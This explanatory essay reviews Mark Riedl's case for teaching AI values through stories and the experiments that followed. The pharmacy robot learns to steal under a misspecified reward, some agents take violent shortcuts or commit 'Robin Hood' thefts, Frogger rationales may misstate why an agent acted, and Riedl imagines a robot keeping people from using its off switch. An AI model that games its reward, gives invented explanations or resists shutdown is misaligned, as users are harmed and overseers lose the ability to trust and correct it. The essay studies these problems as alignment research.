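# Mark Riedl's case for computational narrative intelligence as a human-centered AI goal

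## What Riedl argued in 2016

Computational narrative intelligence is the ability of a computer to craft, tell, understand and respond emotionally to stories. Computer scientists have worked on parts of it since the 1970s, writing programs that invent fairy tales or answer questions about a short text. In 2015 and 2016, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argued that the ability matters well beyond entertainment. He thought machines with this ability would communicate better with people, understand what people want, explain their own behavior in terms a layperson can follow, and learn the values of the society they work in.

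Riedl came to the subject through stories and games. His *Complete C.V.* lists a 2004 doctoral thesis on story generation, and he began teaching game AI at Georgia Tech in 2008. He is now a professor there and directs its Machine Learning Center, according to Georgia Tech's *Fascinating* (2026).

Riedl made the case in two short texts. The first, a popular essay called "Why Artificial Intelligence Should Read and Write Stories", appeared in the Huffington Post on 14 October 2015, according to a teaching guide from the radio program Science Friday. The second, *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (Riedl, 2016), is a position paper, which argues for a direction of research without reporting an experiment. He wrote it for a workshop at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction held in San Jose in May 2016. The workshop's organizers, Gillies, Fiebrink and colleagues (2016), complained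 in *Human-Centered Machine Learning* that people often think of machine learning "in a very impersonal way", which explains the "human-centered goal" in Riedl's subtitle. Whole passages of the essay recur almost word for word in the paper, so the two can safely be treated as one argument. Riedl also wrote a companion paper, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), with Brent Harrison, then a postdoctoral fellow in his lab. It was for a workshop in Phoenix in February 2016 and described a first attempt at building a system that learns values from stories.

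Riedl cited earlier researchers for much of the groundwork. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, had argued that narrative intelligence is one of the abilities that set humans apart from other animals. In 1977, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had proposed that people make sense of everyday situations through "scripts", stock sequences of events such as entering a restaurant, ordering, eating and paying. Riedl also cited the psychologist Jerome Bruner for the idea that stories carry tacit knowledge, including social values.

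### The four claims

Riedl observed that people tell each other stories dozens of times a day, at the dinner table, in newspapers and in classrooms. Computers in 2016 could do little more than repeat stories that humans had written. He argued that a machine that could compose and follow stories should therefore be a better communicator, teacher and entertainer. His examples include a virtual health coach that builds rapport by sharing made-up anecdotes, a training simulator that never runs out of scenarios, and an automated sports reporter that tailors its stories to the audience. This is the least contentious part of his case, because storytelling is already a way of communicating, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. How much difference the skill would make remains an open question.

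Riedl's claim about understanding people starts from the assistants of the day, Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana, whose intelligence he called "alien." He argued that they often fail because they cannot make sense of what a user is trying to accomplish or why. Stories are full of aims and reasons, and answering questions about a story requires working out which event led to which. Authors frequently leave that implicit, so a machine that answers well has followed human purposes, at least on the page. Riedl extended the point to feelings, arguing that a system that can predict how people will respond to a story could avoid upsetting them by accident. He did not show that skill with characters carries over to users. Authors choose characters' motives so that readers can follow them, whereas someone who types four words into an assistant gives it much less to work with.

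Riedl argued that people can recount any procedure as a sequence of events, so a program could recount how it reached a conclusion or why it acted, and what would have happened had circumstances been different. He hypothesized that people without expertise will find such accounts easier to understand, since the human mind "is tuned for narrative understanding". The hypothesis concerns only ease of understanding. A story about a decision can be easy to follow but wrong about how the program made it, and the position paper does not address that possibility.

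The last claim, that machines could learn social values from stories, is the most ambitious and drew the most attention. It needs a longer chain of reasoning than the others.

Riedl was fairly open about which of these claims were guesses, but only across several texts. In the position paper he used the word "hypothesize" only for the claim about explanation. In an April 2016 talk that reused the essay's title, *Why Artificial Intelligence Should Read and Write Stories* (2016), he applied it both to machines understanding people and to people understanding machines. With Harrison he hypothesized that a story-reading machine can learn a culture's values. He argued for the claim about communication from the place of storytelling in human life and never framed it as something to test. Three years later, the two claims about mutual understanding had become his general definition of human-centered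 AI, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Riedl, 2019) divided into systems that understand people socially and culturally and systems that help people understand them.

### Machine enculturation

Machine enculturation is Riedl's term for instilling a society's norms, customs, values and etiquette in a computer. He intended it to help machines relate to people more readily and avoid harming them, physically or psychologically, or causing social disruption. It is a proposed route to value alignment, which Riedl and Harrison defined as the property of an intelligent agent that can pursue only goals beneficial to humans. Enculturation and value alignment differ slightly, since some of a society's customs may benefit nobody.

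Riedl argued that nobody can write down all the values a robot would need. A programmer who tried to list everything a robot should not do would never finish, and Riedl called the task intractable for any setting as complicated as the real world. In an excerpt reprinted in *Why Robots (and Executives) Should Read Fiction* (2017), he wrote that in a perfect world humanity would come with a "user manual" that engineers could scan into a computer, but no such manual exists. If engineers cannot write the values in, perhaps a machine can learn them from examples. Riedl told an interviewer in March 2016 for Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil* that no large collection of moral and immoral behavior exists for a machine to study. There is, however, a very large collection of stories.

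Riedl argued that stories could be used instead because writers put values into them without meaning to. The stories a culture produces "implicitly encode the values of the writers", he said in an interview for WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, and he hoped that a machine could work backward from the stories to the values. The essay gives everyday examples of such values. Diners don't run into the restaurant kitchen and grab food, and employees follow a certain protocol with the boss. Hardly anyone could say when they learned these rules, and stories about restaurants don't state them, but the characters still follow them.

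For his final premise, Riedl proposed reading fictional heroes as members of a culture who enact its values, whether they are eating out or saving the world. He also mentioned the fable in which George Washington confesses to chopping down a cherry tree. If heroes mostly do what their culture approves of, a machine can treat their actions as demonstrations of how to behave. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and there are exceptions such as Robin Hood, who is a thief. People soon disputed which stories a machine should read.

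Riedl's example is a robot sent to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. The robot is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most numerical reward. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot earns 10 points for bringing the medicine home and loses 1 point for each action it takes, a common way to encourage efficiency. Buying the medicine takes six actions (walk to the bank, withdraw cash, walk to the pharmacy, wait in line, pay, walk home) and earns 4 points. Stealing it takes three (walk to the pharmacy, grab the medicine, run home) and earns 7. A robot successfully trained on this reward will therefore learn to steal.

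A programmer could add a penalty for theft to the reward. The robot might then push to the front of the line, since that also saves a step. The programmer would need another penalty for that, and more for everything else people take for granted in a shop. Riedl would rather give the robot stories in which people go to the bank, stand in line and pay, and reward it for doing as they do.

The pharmacy robot example illustrates the kind of danger Riedl had in mind. When Vice asked him about recent dramatic warnings about AI from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, he said he did not believe in "Skynet scenarios", a reference to the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He expected harm from systems that have no concept of harm. The danger from the pharmacy robot comes from a badly chosen measure of success rather than malice. Riedl's paper with Harrison has a wider scope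 than the interview. Its abstract concerns "artificial general intelligence", a machine with the full range of human abilities, and requires successful alignment to rule out both intentional and unintentional harm, although the method mainly addresses the unintentional kind.

### Four things that make stories hard to learn from

Riedl said machine enculturation would depend on researchers first overcoming a set of problems in machine learning. He thought that extracting values from stories would likely require human-level comprehension, because authors so rarely make those values explicit.

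Earlier programs had avoided the problems by having humans supply the knowledge. Riedl's own story planner searched for a chain of actions leading from an opening situation to a chosen ending, and a person had to define every action beforehand. In a Little Red Riding Hood example from Riedl's later slides, *Automated Story Generation as a Lens for Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, the wolf can eat Granny only if he knows her, both of them are alive, he is awake and nobody has eaten her yet. Such a program tells coherent stories, but only within the small world its author has described. Riedl therefore wanted machines to learn from existing stories, which raised the four difficulties he listed.

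Writers leave out what they expect readers to know already. The same slides contain a four-sentence story in which John orders food at a restaurant, spots his old friend Sally, joins tables with her, and later pays and leaves, with no mention that anyone ate. Similarly, a news report of a bank robbery contains whatever made that robbery unusual, so a machine that read thousands of such reports might never learn what bank robberies have in common. Riedl suggested that every story worth telling is in some sense an outlier.

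This creates a problem for his case for enculturation. If people tell stories about departures from the ordinary, then a collection of stories is a skewed sample of how people behave, and the most polite behavior may be recorded the least. Riedl replied that when a story treats an event as surprising, a machine can infer that the opposite is normal. He added that researchers can pay people over the internet to write deliberately typical stories, and that children's books often spell out what happens at the doctor's office or on the first day of school. These are reasonable suggestions, but the last two rely on a special kind of story, and the original idea was appealing because humanity had already written the material.

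Machines also lack common sense, which people accumulate over a lifetime in the physical world. Nobody needs to read that things fall down, or that people kick balls and not bricks. Riedl thought that machines might learn some of this from pictures and video, especially when they could learn from a story and its illustrations together.

Figurative language is another problem, because human stories constantly use metaphor and metonymy (naming a thing by something associated with it, as when "the crown" stands for a monarch). A program that takes such phrases literally will misread the events, and presumably the values too. Most story research on this problem had focused on analogy, matching the parts of one thing to the parts of another.

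The fourth difficulty, creativity, affects telling stories more than understanding them. Neural networks of the time could learn patterns from a body of stories and produce text with similar patterns, but the results had "not fared well". Riedl gave two reasons. Human stories are so complex that learning from them requires very large training sets. Also, an event on the last page may depend on one from the first, so a program cannot choose what happens next from the current situation alone. He wanted a model of how people invent things, and favored the theory of conceptual blending, in which new ideas arise when someone merges two existing mental models. No one had yet made conceptual blending work for stories with neural networks.

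Stories are also hard for a robot to use as instructions, because characters do things the robot physically cannot do and narrators jump backward and forward in time. But Riedl thought stories had one advantage over watching people, since an author can write down what a character is thinking.

### From knowing a norm to following it

Even if researchers solved every one of these problems, and a machine could read any novel and report accurately what the novel's society expects, the machine would not necessarily behave well. Riedl wrote that agents which act in accordance with social values "will naturally avoid" situations that harm people. That is nearly a tautology, and the difficulty is getting an agent to act in accordance with those values. In the paper's closing section, he described the aim as machines that behave as people do "or understand human wants, needs, and desires". These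 are quite different achievements, since confidence tricksters understand social norms extremely well without following them.

This seems to be the weakest step in the argument. In the pharmacy example, the honest errand scores 4 and the theft scores 7, and neither score depends on whether the robot knows the norm against stealing. A robot could have read every story in the library and could correctly say whether theft is wrong, but its training would still push it toward the theft.

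In a system they named Quixote, Riedl and Harrison connected the norm to the choice of action by turning the stories into a reward. In the toy example, the robot could get a bonus of *b* points for each action that also occurs in the stories. All six honest actions qualify, for a total of 4 + 6*b*. Two of the thief's three actions qualify, the walk there and the trip home, for 7 + 2*b*. The honest plan scores higher if *b* is greater than 0.75, but with a smaller bonus the robot still steals. The stories don't specify the size of the bonus, so a person has to decide how much weight to give conformity relative to efficiency.

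In those slides, Riedl listed finding social conventions in stories and acting consistently with them as separate steps. Later work in the same line also separated them. In *Practical AI Value Alignment Using Stories*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Kentucky, Nahian (2023) first trained models on a children's comic strip to recognize behavior that society expects. Nahian then gave an agent one reward for its task and another based on those models' judgments, and needed a technique for balancing the two.

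A system can also behave well with little understanding. In remarks published on the technology news site Slashdot, Riedl said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal", and that it "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating the stories it was given. Its good conduct came from the reward, with very little of the understanding that the position paper treated as central. That may be enough for a simple errand, but a robot with only this kind of preference has no rule to fall back on if the bank is closed and none of its stories mention a closed bank.

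## Experiments that trained agents and classifiers on stories

In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) also simulated the pharmacy errand in a small grid called Pharmacy World, with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home either strong drugs, which required money and a prescription, or weak drugs, which required only money. It could also steal. To get a prescription, it needed an examination, which failed one time in four.

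The reward came from a plot graph, a diagram of which events must precede others and which rule each other out. The graph allowed 213 versions of the errand, which Harrison and Riedl arranged as a trajectory tree, where each path from root to tip is one acceptable order of events. Each new event the agent reached in the tree earned up to 10 points, depending on how many of the 213 versions included it, and anything else lost it 1 point. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent never stole. It went to the clinic, withdrew money and bought the strong drugs. If the clinic's examination failed, it tried the doctor's office after the bank. If that failed too, which should happen about once in sixteen runs, it bought the weak drugs.

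Riedl's argument predicts this result, but Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph by hand, without input from storytellers. The experiment shows that a reward based on a plot graph can produce an honest shopper, not that a machine can derive such a reward from stories. Harrison and Riedl also included the weak drugs so that the agent could always finish without stealing, so it never faced a situation like the closed bank.

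In *Designing a Moral Machine*, a more dramatic account in Discover magazine, the journalist Jonathon Keats describes an agent that learned from crowdsourced stories about going to the pharmacy. Riedl reported more than 90 percent success, but Keats does not explain what counted as success. The agent also committed "Robin Hood crimes", stealing the medicine when the need was urgent and money was short. Pharmacy World, as Harrison and Riedl described it, had no urgent cases and always left the agent something it could buy, so the thefts presumably come from a different version. Keats saw the thefts as a sign of the human capacity to break rules for higher moral ends. A simpler explanation is that an agent of this kind will steal whenever it cannot get the medicine honestly and stealing still earns a reward.

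### A bank robbery learned from sixty stories

Later in 2016, Harrison and Riedl's *Learning From Stories* used real stories in Quixote. These were 60 accounts of a bank robbery that Riedl's lab had already collected from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers wrote simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns, about a robber named John and a teller named Sally. These are the deliberately typical stories that Riedl had suggested commissioning. He told Science Friday that the training stories of this period were "really kind of procedures".

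Scheherazade, an earlier story-generating system from the same lab, cleaned up the stories. It groups sentences with similar meanings into clusters, treats each cluster as one event, and discards sentences that fit no cluster. It then works out which orders of events are possible. The 60 stories yielded about 350,000 plots, most of them the same events slightly rearranged. Scheherazade passes its plot graph to Quixote, according to Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*.

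Quixote next has to connect the events to things the agent can do, since the storytellers knew nothing about the simulated bank. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, such that words people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. Adding up the word vectors gives a vector for a whole sentence or for the label of an action. The similarity between an event E and an action A is then

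sim(E, A) = (1/n) × Σ cos(e, A)

where n is the number of sentences in the event's cluster, e is the vector of each sentence in turn, and cos is a standard measure that equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. If the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold, Quixote treats the action as a match for the event. It deletes events that match nothing and builds the trajectory tree from what remains.

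An action that advances the plot earns 2 points times its similarity, so an action with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1.6. Every other action loses the agent 1 point. Stories are full of acts that can be repeated, and if entering the bank always earned points, the agent could walk in and out forever. To prevent this, Quixote uses the tree to track how far the story has gone and rewards an event only when it comes next.

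Robbery World, the simulated bank, offers 97 actions, and the agent chooses them for every character, including Sally and the police. Harrison and Riedl first trained the agent without stories. When they rewarded it for reaching any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he took anything. When they rewarded it for John leaving with the money, John walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without interacting with anyone. These solutions were efficient but didn't resemble a robbery as people tell it.

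With stories, the result depended on the matching:

| Matching of events to actions | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | Learned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | not given | not given | Followed a plot from the stories |
| Threshold 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Followed a plot, but without the police |
| Threshold 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Close to the hand-matched version |
| Threshold 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John kept showing Sally the gun |

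Harrison and Riedl counted all four as successes because, in each case, the events that earned the agent points formed one of the plots. That is a lenient test, since at 0.6 the program found matches where none existed. For example, no action in Robbery World corresponds to "John sees Sally", but the program had to pair the event with something. It matched showing the gun to many different events, and a false match at 0.6 still earned 1.2 points, not much less than a good one. Harrison and Riedl conceded that most people would probably find the result unnatural, but they did not ask anyone.

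The sample story that Harrison and Riedl print ends with John's arrest and conviction, which a parent would point to as the moral. At 0.8, the program found no match for what the police do in the stories, so it deleted those events, and the agent learned a robbery without the police.

But the agent learned to rob a bank in every version. Riedl's argument relied on heroes who enact their culture's values, and here the main character is a criminal whose actions earned points just as the honest shopper's had. The reward doesn't distinguish stories about how to behave from stories about how people misbehave. Quixote teaches an agent to follow a script, which a person has to pick. Robbery World therefore gives little support to the claim that machines can learn values from stories. This doesn't make the study a failure by its own standards, since it offered Quixote as a tool for game designers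 who cannot program and who want believable characters, including villains.

### A children's comic as a source of labels

To learn values from stories, a machine would need ones that mark conduct as good or bad. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine Highlights, in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. The team, which included Riedl and Harrison, could therefore label every sentence about Gallant as normative (conforming to what a given society expects) and every sentence about Goofus as non-normative. Because the strip already existed, the team also didn't have to pay for new stories, as Quixote had required.

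The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the two names with pronouns so that a program could not rely on them. They used half of the sentences for training and half for testing. The best classifier started from BERT, a neural network that Google had already trained on a large amount of general text. It labeled 90.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 61.4% for BERT without training on the comic.

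Twenty people who labeled sentences from the strip matched its own labels 81.8% of the time. The classifier had seen hundreds of examples of the behavior the strip presents as good, and the people had not, so the comparison doesn't show that the classifier understands norms better than people do. The people also worked under instructions written for the project's other texts, which asked them whether the behavior would be surprising, and good behavior can be surprising too.

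Classifiers that work only on the Goofus strips in *Highlights* would have little use, so Frazier and colleagues also tested theirs on two other kinds of story. One was *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers, from which they first removed the racist and misogynistic entries. The other was a set of plot summaries from fan sites for *Star Wars*, *Doctor Who* and similar science fiction. Five workers labeled each item. Before testing, the team removed the harder cases by dropping items on which the workers disagreed too much, which left 555 items from *Plotto* and 445 from science fiction.

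The main test was zero-shot transfer, in which a trained model faces a new kind of text without further training on it. BERT scored 74.1% on *Plotto* and 65.0% on science fiction. These figures look respectable until one asks what a program could score by giving the same answer every time. Frazier and colleagues do not list that figure, but their other results determine it. Besides accuracy they give precision (the share of items a model puts in a class that belong there) and recall (the share of items belonging to the class that the model finds). If p is the share of items in the class, then

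p × (1 − recall) + p × recall × (1/precision − 1) = 1 − accuracy

because both sides count the model's errors. BERT's results on *Plotto* were 0.535 for recall, 0.494 for precision and 0.741 for accuracy, which makes p about 0.26. Roughly three quarters of the items belonged to the other class, and a program that always chose it would have done as well as BERT. The same calculation gives about 63% for science fiction. The table adds XLNet, a rival to BERT that the team trained in the same way.

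| Test text | Same answer every time | BERT, zero-shot | XLNet, zero-shot | BERT, further trained | XLNet, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% | 54.3% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | about 63% | 65.0% | 73.1% | 87.4% | 83.9% |

The classifiers showed some zero-shot transfer, but it was weak. BERT's Matthews correlation was 0.34 on *Plotto* and 0.38 on science fiction, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. This was far from the "strong prior" that Frazier and colleagues hoped for. The classifiers performed well on the new texts only after training on labeled examples from them.

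*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the 2019 study, gives that study's zero-shot transfer scores as 83% and 85%. The 2019 tables contain no such scores, and the closest numbers in them are for models that had further training. The discrepancy matters because the follow-up used the classifier zero-shot. This section uses the figures from the 2019 tables.

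### Agents with the classifier as a guide

The 2019 team had suggested that the classifier could serve as a normative prior, which biases an agent toward actions the classifier labels normative. Al Nahian and colleagues tried this in three small text worlds, where the agent reads a description of its situation and picks a command from a list. Fifty paid workers wrote fuller descriptions of the commands so that the experimenters' phrasing would not determine the outcome, and the classifier scored those descriptions.

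Two of the agents used the classifier to scale the reward for the task. A third used policy shaping, which leaves the reward alone and alters the choice of command. The agent's own network gives each command a score L, and commands with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. The classifier adds two scores for the same command, N for normative and M for non-normative. The shaped score is

L′ = L × (N − M)

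Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives "shoot the robbers" 2.0 and "convince them to surrender" 1.5, and the classifier's N − M is 0.5 for the shooting and 1.2 for the persuasion. Multiplying gives shaped scores of 1.0 and 1.8, so persuasion becomes the likelier choice. Because scores of this kind can be negative, the formula can also turn two unfavorable scores into a favorable one. For example, a command with L = −2 and N − M = −1 ends up with +2.

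In Playground World, the agent prepares for a game with its team and can be kind or unkind to teammates without penalty. The shaped agent and one of the others settled at roughly 40% normative actions, while an agent trained on the task alone learned not to take them. All of them reached the maximum task score. The 40% should be read with some caution, because Al Nahian and colleagues define a normative action as any that is neither on the shortest route to finishing nor a cause of failure. Read literally, that definition includes making fun of a teammate.

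Superhero World most resembles the pharmacy errand. The agent has to stop a bank robbery, either quickly, by beating up an informant and shooting the robbers, or more slowly, by doing the informant a favor and talking the robbers into surrendering. The agent trained on the task alone took the violent shortcut. The two agents with scaled rewards almost always took the slower route, and the shaped agent took it more often than not. This is the best evidence for Riedl's idea in this line of research, because the labels came from stories written for children and the agents gave up a shortcut.

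In Clerk World, the agent works in a post office and earns points for stamping forms. Each time it helps a customer or a colleague, it loses the chance to earn points for one form. The agents with scaled rewards hardly helped anyone, perhaps because helping earns no task reward, and multiplying zero by a classifier's score still gives zero. Only the shaped agent helped regularly, and its task score fell to about 40% of the best observed. Al Nahian and colleagues add that the decline late in training did not come from more frequent helping, so helping does not fully explain the lost points.

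The classifier's scores for individual commands make the good results rather puzzling, because they don't seem to reflect a grasp of American manners. Al Nahian and colleagues list average scores for 36 commands, and only five are more non-normative than normative: beating the informant and going north, south, east and west. "Make fun others" averages 0.324 for normative and 0.202 for non-normative, a slightly wider margin than "aid", at 0.360 and 0.250. Shooting the robbers also scores marginally better than prompting them to surrender. In Superhero World the classifier did rank asking the informant above beating him, which may have been enough to steer the agents toward the slower route.

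The wording of commands also affected how an agent behaved. Al Nahian and colleagues trained one of the agents in Superhero World three times, each time with a different worker's phrasing of the commands. The agent strongly preferred normative actions with two sets of phrases but mixed normative and violent actions with the third, although all three sets described the same actions. The team warned against using such models in real settings and pointed out that anyone could reverse the classifier's output to get a badly behaved agent.

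*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes a later version of policy shaping that steers agents after training, so developers can adjust individual ethical attributes without retraining the agents. The paper tests this method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games.

### The 2025 release of the comic-strip data

*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) made the comic itself available to other researchers. The release contains the 1,387 texts and 819 of the pictures. It also labels each illustrated action with the principle it upholds or violates, such as being responsible, from a list of 27. These labels partly address a weakness of the earlier data, which recorded that Goofus was wrong but not the reason.

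The team first asked 150 paid workers to choose the principles, but the workers agreed only moderately, because one action can fall under several principles and people understood the principles differently. The team then gave the job to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Human reviewers accepted at least one of its two suggestions in 93 of 100 sampled cases, and both in 61. Accepting a suggestion is easier than choosing independently from 27 options, so these results don't show that the disagreement had gone away. Using a model to assign values to stories also reverses the 2016 proposal, in which machines would learn values from stories.

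A new BERT classifier labeled 94% of the test sentences correctly as normative or non-normative. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier reached only 62%, which suggests that the BERT classifier had learned more than to distinguish positive from negative sentiment. On the smaller set of texts with pictures, BERT reached only 73% from the words alone, and a model that also used the pictures reached 77%. A shortage of data probably does not fully explain the lower accuracy, because the smaller set had 655 training examples, nearly as many as the 2019 classifier needed to reach 90.8%.

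The team also gives an example that is difficult for its classifiers. A boy tells his father that he thinks he broke the camera and that he is sorry. Breaking the camera was wrong and admitting it was right, but the classifier has to give the sentence a single label.

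## Later evidence from explanation studies and language models

Riedl's claim about explanation is the easiest of his four to test on ordinary people, because researchers can show them an agent at work, attach different explanations to its moves and ask which ones help. Riedl's group did this with *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to produce the kind of remark a person might make after each move. They acknowledged that such a remark need not reflect how the agent had actually decided. But they argued that people who don't fully know why they acted also make up a plausible reason when pressed, and that listeners accept it as some insight into the person's mind.

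### Explanations for a frog

The team recorded 12 people from three continents thinking aloud as they played. The players matched their own remarks to their moves, producing 225 pairs. The team used these pairs to write a grammar that could generate similar remarks for any position, so that every move had a known correct answer. On three maps, the network produced the right kind of remark, meaning the kind a player would have made, 69% to 80% of the time. Always giving the most common kind would have scored 17% to 20%. The network's input also included the board after the move, which no agent could have seen while choosing.

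Fifty-three people recruited through Mechanical Turk then judged the explanations. They imagined that they were stuck inside a protective dome and relied on robots to fetch their food, and they watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing. The robots behaved identically, but one gave the network's remarks, one only announced its action ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical scores. The remarks received the most first-place rankings, the announcements the most second-place rankings, and the scores the most third-place rankings. All the differences were statistically significant. One participant wrote that the explaining robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

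This partly supports Riedl, since people preferred reasons in everyday language to numbers. But the comparison was an easy one, because neither alternative gave a reason in words. A fairer test of his hypothesis would include a robot that described its actual decision procedure in plain English without telling a story. The team later called the goal of this stage "an existence proof" in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020).

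In a larger follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a network on explanations that players had actually given. Sixty people played a version of *Frogger* that paused for ten seconds after each move so that they could explain it aloud. Software transcribed their words, and the players could correct the text. The team collected more than 2,000 explanations and trained two versions of the network on them. The focused version received only the 7-by-7 patch of squares around the frog and gave short explanations about the next step. The whole-board version received everything on the screen and gave longer explanations that looked further ahead.

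The team showed 128 raters five moves, each with a network's explanation, a human explanation that three researchers had picked as the best, and a human explanation drawn at random. Raters scored each explanation on whether it gave them confidence in the character, seemed human, justified the move and helped them understand the character's behavior. Both versions of the network scored higher than the random explanations on all four questions, and the best human explanations scored higher than both versions. The team acknowledged that random explanations were a weak baseline, and that beating them showed only that the network's output was not nonsense.

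Another 65 people compared the two versions directly. They preferred the whole-board explanations by 48 to 15 on confidence in the agent. They also preferred them for how a companion robot should explain its behavior, by 46 to 17 when it made a mistake and by 45 to 18 when it did something unexpected but not wrong.

These ratings don't measure whether an explanation was true. The 2019 study had no machine decisions to explain, because human players made the moves in the videos. The team fed those moves to the network, which generated reasons for them. For the same move to the right, the focused version's explanation mentioned cars to the left and in front, while the whole-board version's mentioned wanting to be more centered and have more time to react. Both explanations are sensible, but the study could not determine which, if either, gave the cause of the move.

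Participants nevertheless treated the explanations as a view into the agent's thinking. One wrote that knowing its plans "would allow me to catch mistakes earlier", and another expected to find the fault in its reasoning and fix it. A true explanation could help with both, but an invented one may lead the user to fix the wrong thing. The preference for whole-board explanations could make this problem worse. Ehsan and colleagues found that a reinforcement learning agent plays *Frogger* well when it sees only a small window. A whole-board explanation for such an agent could cite logs it had never taken into account.

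The evidence on ease of understanding is also indirect. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) points out that the *Frogger* work mainly measured whether people felt they understood, and measures how well they perform a task instead. A simple test of understanding for *Frogger* would be to ask people to predict the frog's next move. The explanations are also barely stories, since most are a sentence or two long, without the sequence of events or the account of what might have happened otherwise that Riedl described in 2016. The studies give fairly good evidence that people like human-sounding reasons, but very little that stories help them understand machines.

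Mark Riedl's Georgia Tech profile page lists mechanistic interpretability among his recent interests. Researchers in that field study the computations inside a neural network, so their methods might eventually let someone check an explanation of a network's behavior against the real cause.

### Riedl's position in 2019

Riedl drew on the *Frogger* work in his 2019 essay on human-centered AI. He wrote that rationales promote "trust, rapport, familiarity, and comfort" in non-experts operating robots, although the *Frogger* participants had only watched videos. He was more careful about accuracy, saying that rationales would probably be only part of the solution and leaving open how incorrect ones affect trust. He also argued that people whose robot has failed mostly want a remedy. He said they must first find out whether a sensor, the robot's model or its training data was to blame, but an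 invented reason is poorly suited to that task.

The essay keeps the pharmacy robot example and the case for learning from stories, but adds news, encyclopedias, cartoons, photographs and video as sources. Riedl called the robot's theft a "commonsense goal failure" and blamed the person who had left part of the goal unstated. He also overstated the pharmacy experiment by saying that the agent had trained on written stories, when it had trained on a hand-drawn plot graph. He attributed the agent's honesty to stories being "more often than not positive examples of behavior", although the bank robbery stories were not positive examples.

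He went further on fairness than he had in 2016. He suggested that if a system can reason about the norms of the people it deals with, it could avoid discrimination even in situations its developers had not foreseen. This would work only where the norms themselves are fair, unlike those in the racist entries of *Plotto*.

Riedl expressed a similar optimism in an undated HuffPost interview, *Ethics And Creativity In Artificial Intelligence*. The better a system understands people's values, he said, "the less conflict there'll be". Yet in the same interview he expected that future robots could learn that they have an off switch and how to keep people from using it. Such a robot might understand that its owner wants the switch to work and still prevent its use.

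### Language models and the trouble with plots

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text on a very large body of writing, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions. Quixote had 60 stories about one robbery, whereas the training data for these models includes a vast number of stories and much else. The models are therefore relevant to all four difficulties that Riedl listed in 2016.

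Training on more than stories matters most for the knowledge that storytellers leave out. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Riedl and Deven Desai of Georgia Tech's business college point out that the training text includes product reviews, travel itineraries and people's accounts of how they solved problems. Models can therefore often explain how to do an everyday task. For example, a novelist may omit the details of checking in to a hotel, but someone else has described them in a review. Riedl was less hopeful a few years earlier in *ama with mark riedl*, an undated question-and-answer session with the game company Hidden Door from around 2022. He said there was plenty of text but little record of everyday behavior, because people rarely write about what they do by habit. He was still trying to extract that behavior from stories.

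Acting with common sense is a harder test than describing a task. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees, and an airline chatbot that authorized a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The egg purchase is a less obvious error than it looks, because a shortage can make a high price normal. The agent then has to judge whether its user would still want the eggs. Everyday metaphor is mostly no longer an obstacle. A chatbot asked what "the crown" means in a headline will normally get it right, though following an image through a long poem is much harder.

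Plot troubled Riedl for longer. In slides from about 2022, Riedl explained that a language model chooses each word from the probability

Pr(wordₙ | wordₙ₋ₖ, …, wordₙ₋₁)

that is, how likely each possible next word is, given the *k* words before it. He called this backward-looking. Storytellers also choose an event for where it will lead, and nothing in the formula refers to an ending. His example begins with a hungry dog watching her owner eat. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, continued it with a hunter carrying a sword, a house full of blood and a dangerous wolf, with very little connecting them.

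His group chose a goal for each story, such as a marriage, and grouped verbs by how close they usually come to that event. During training, they rewarded the model whenever its next sentence moved into a closer group. The stories reached their goals more than 93% of the time but did not always make sense. In a sample whose goal was a discovery, a company breeds a super tobacco, beetles survive inside the cigarettes, and the story ends with "Alex seeing Cameron dead but doors closing." Riedl concluded that the method improved coherence without guaranteeing it. In the Hidden Door session, he said that fluent sentences were no longer the bottleneck, but he called even the larger models "horrible at creating coherent plot lines".

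That judgment is now out of date for short fiction. Current chatbots write coherent short stories on request while still producing text one piece at a time, so predicting from what came before was evidently less of a barrier than it seemed in 2022. Originality is harder to assess, partly because researchers don't agree on what to look for. TWIML AI's podcast episode *AI Storytelling Systems with Mark Riedl* (2021) covers the lack of good theory about intentional creativity. In 2016 Riedl had hoped that conceptual blending would provide such a theory, but the remedy in his slides was training toward a goal.

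### Fletcher's argument that computers cannot tell stories

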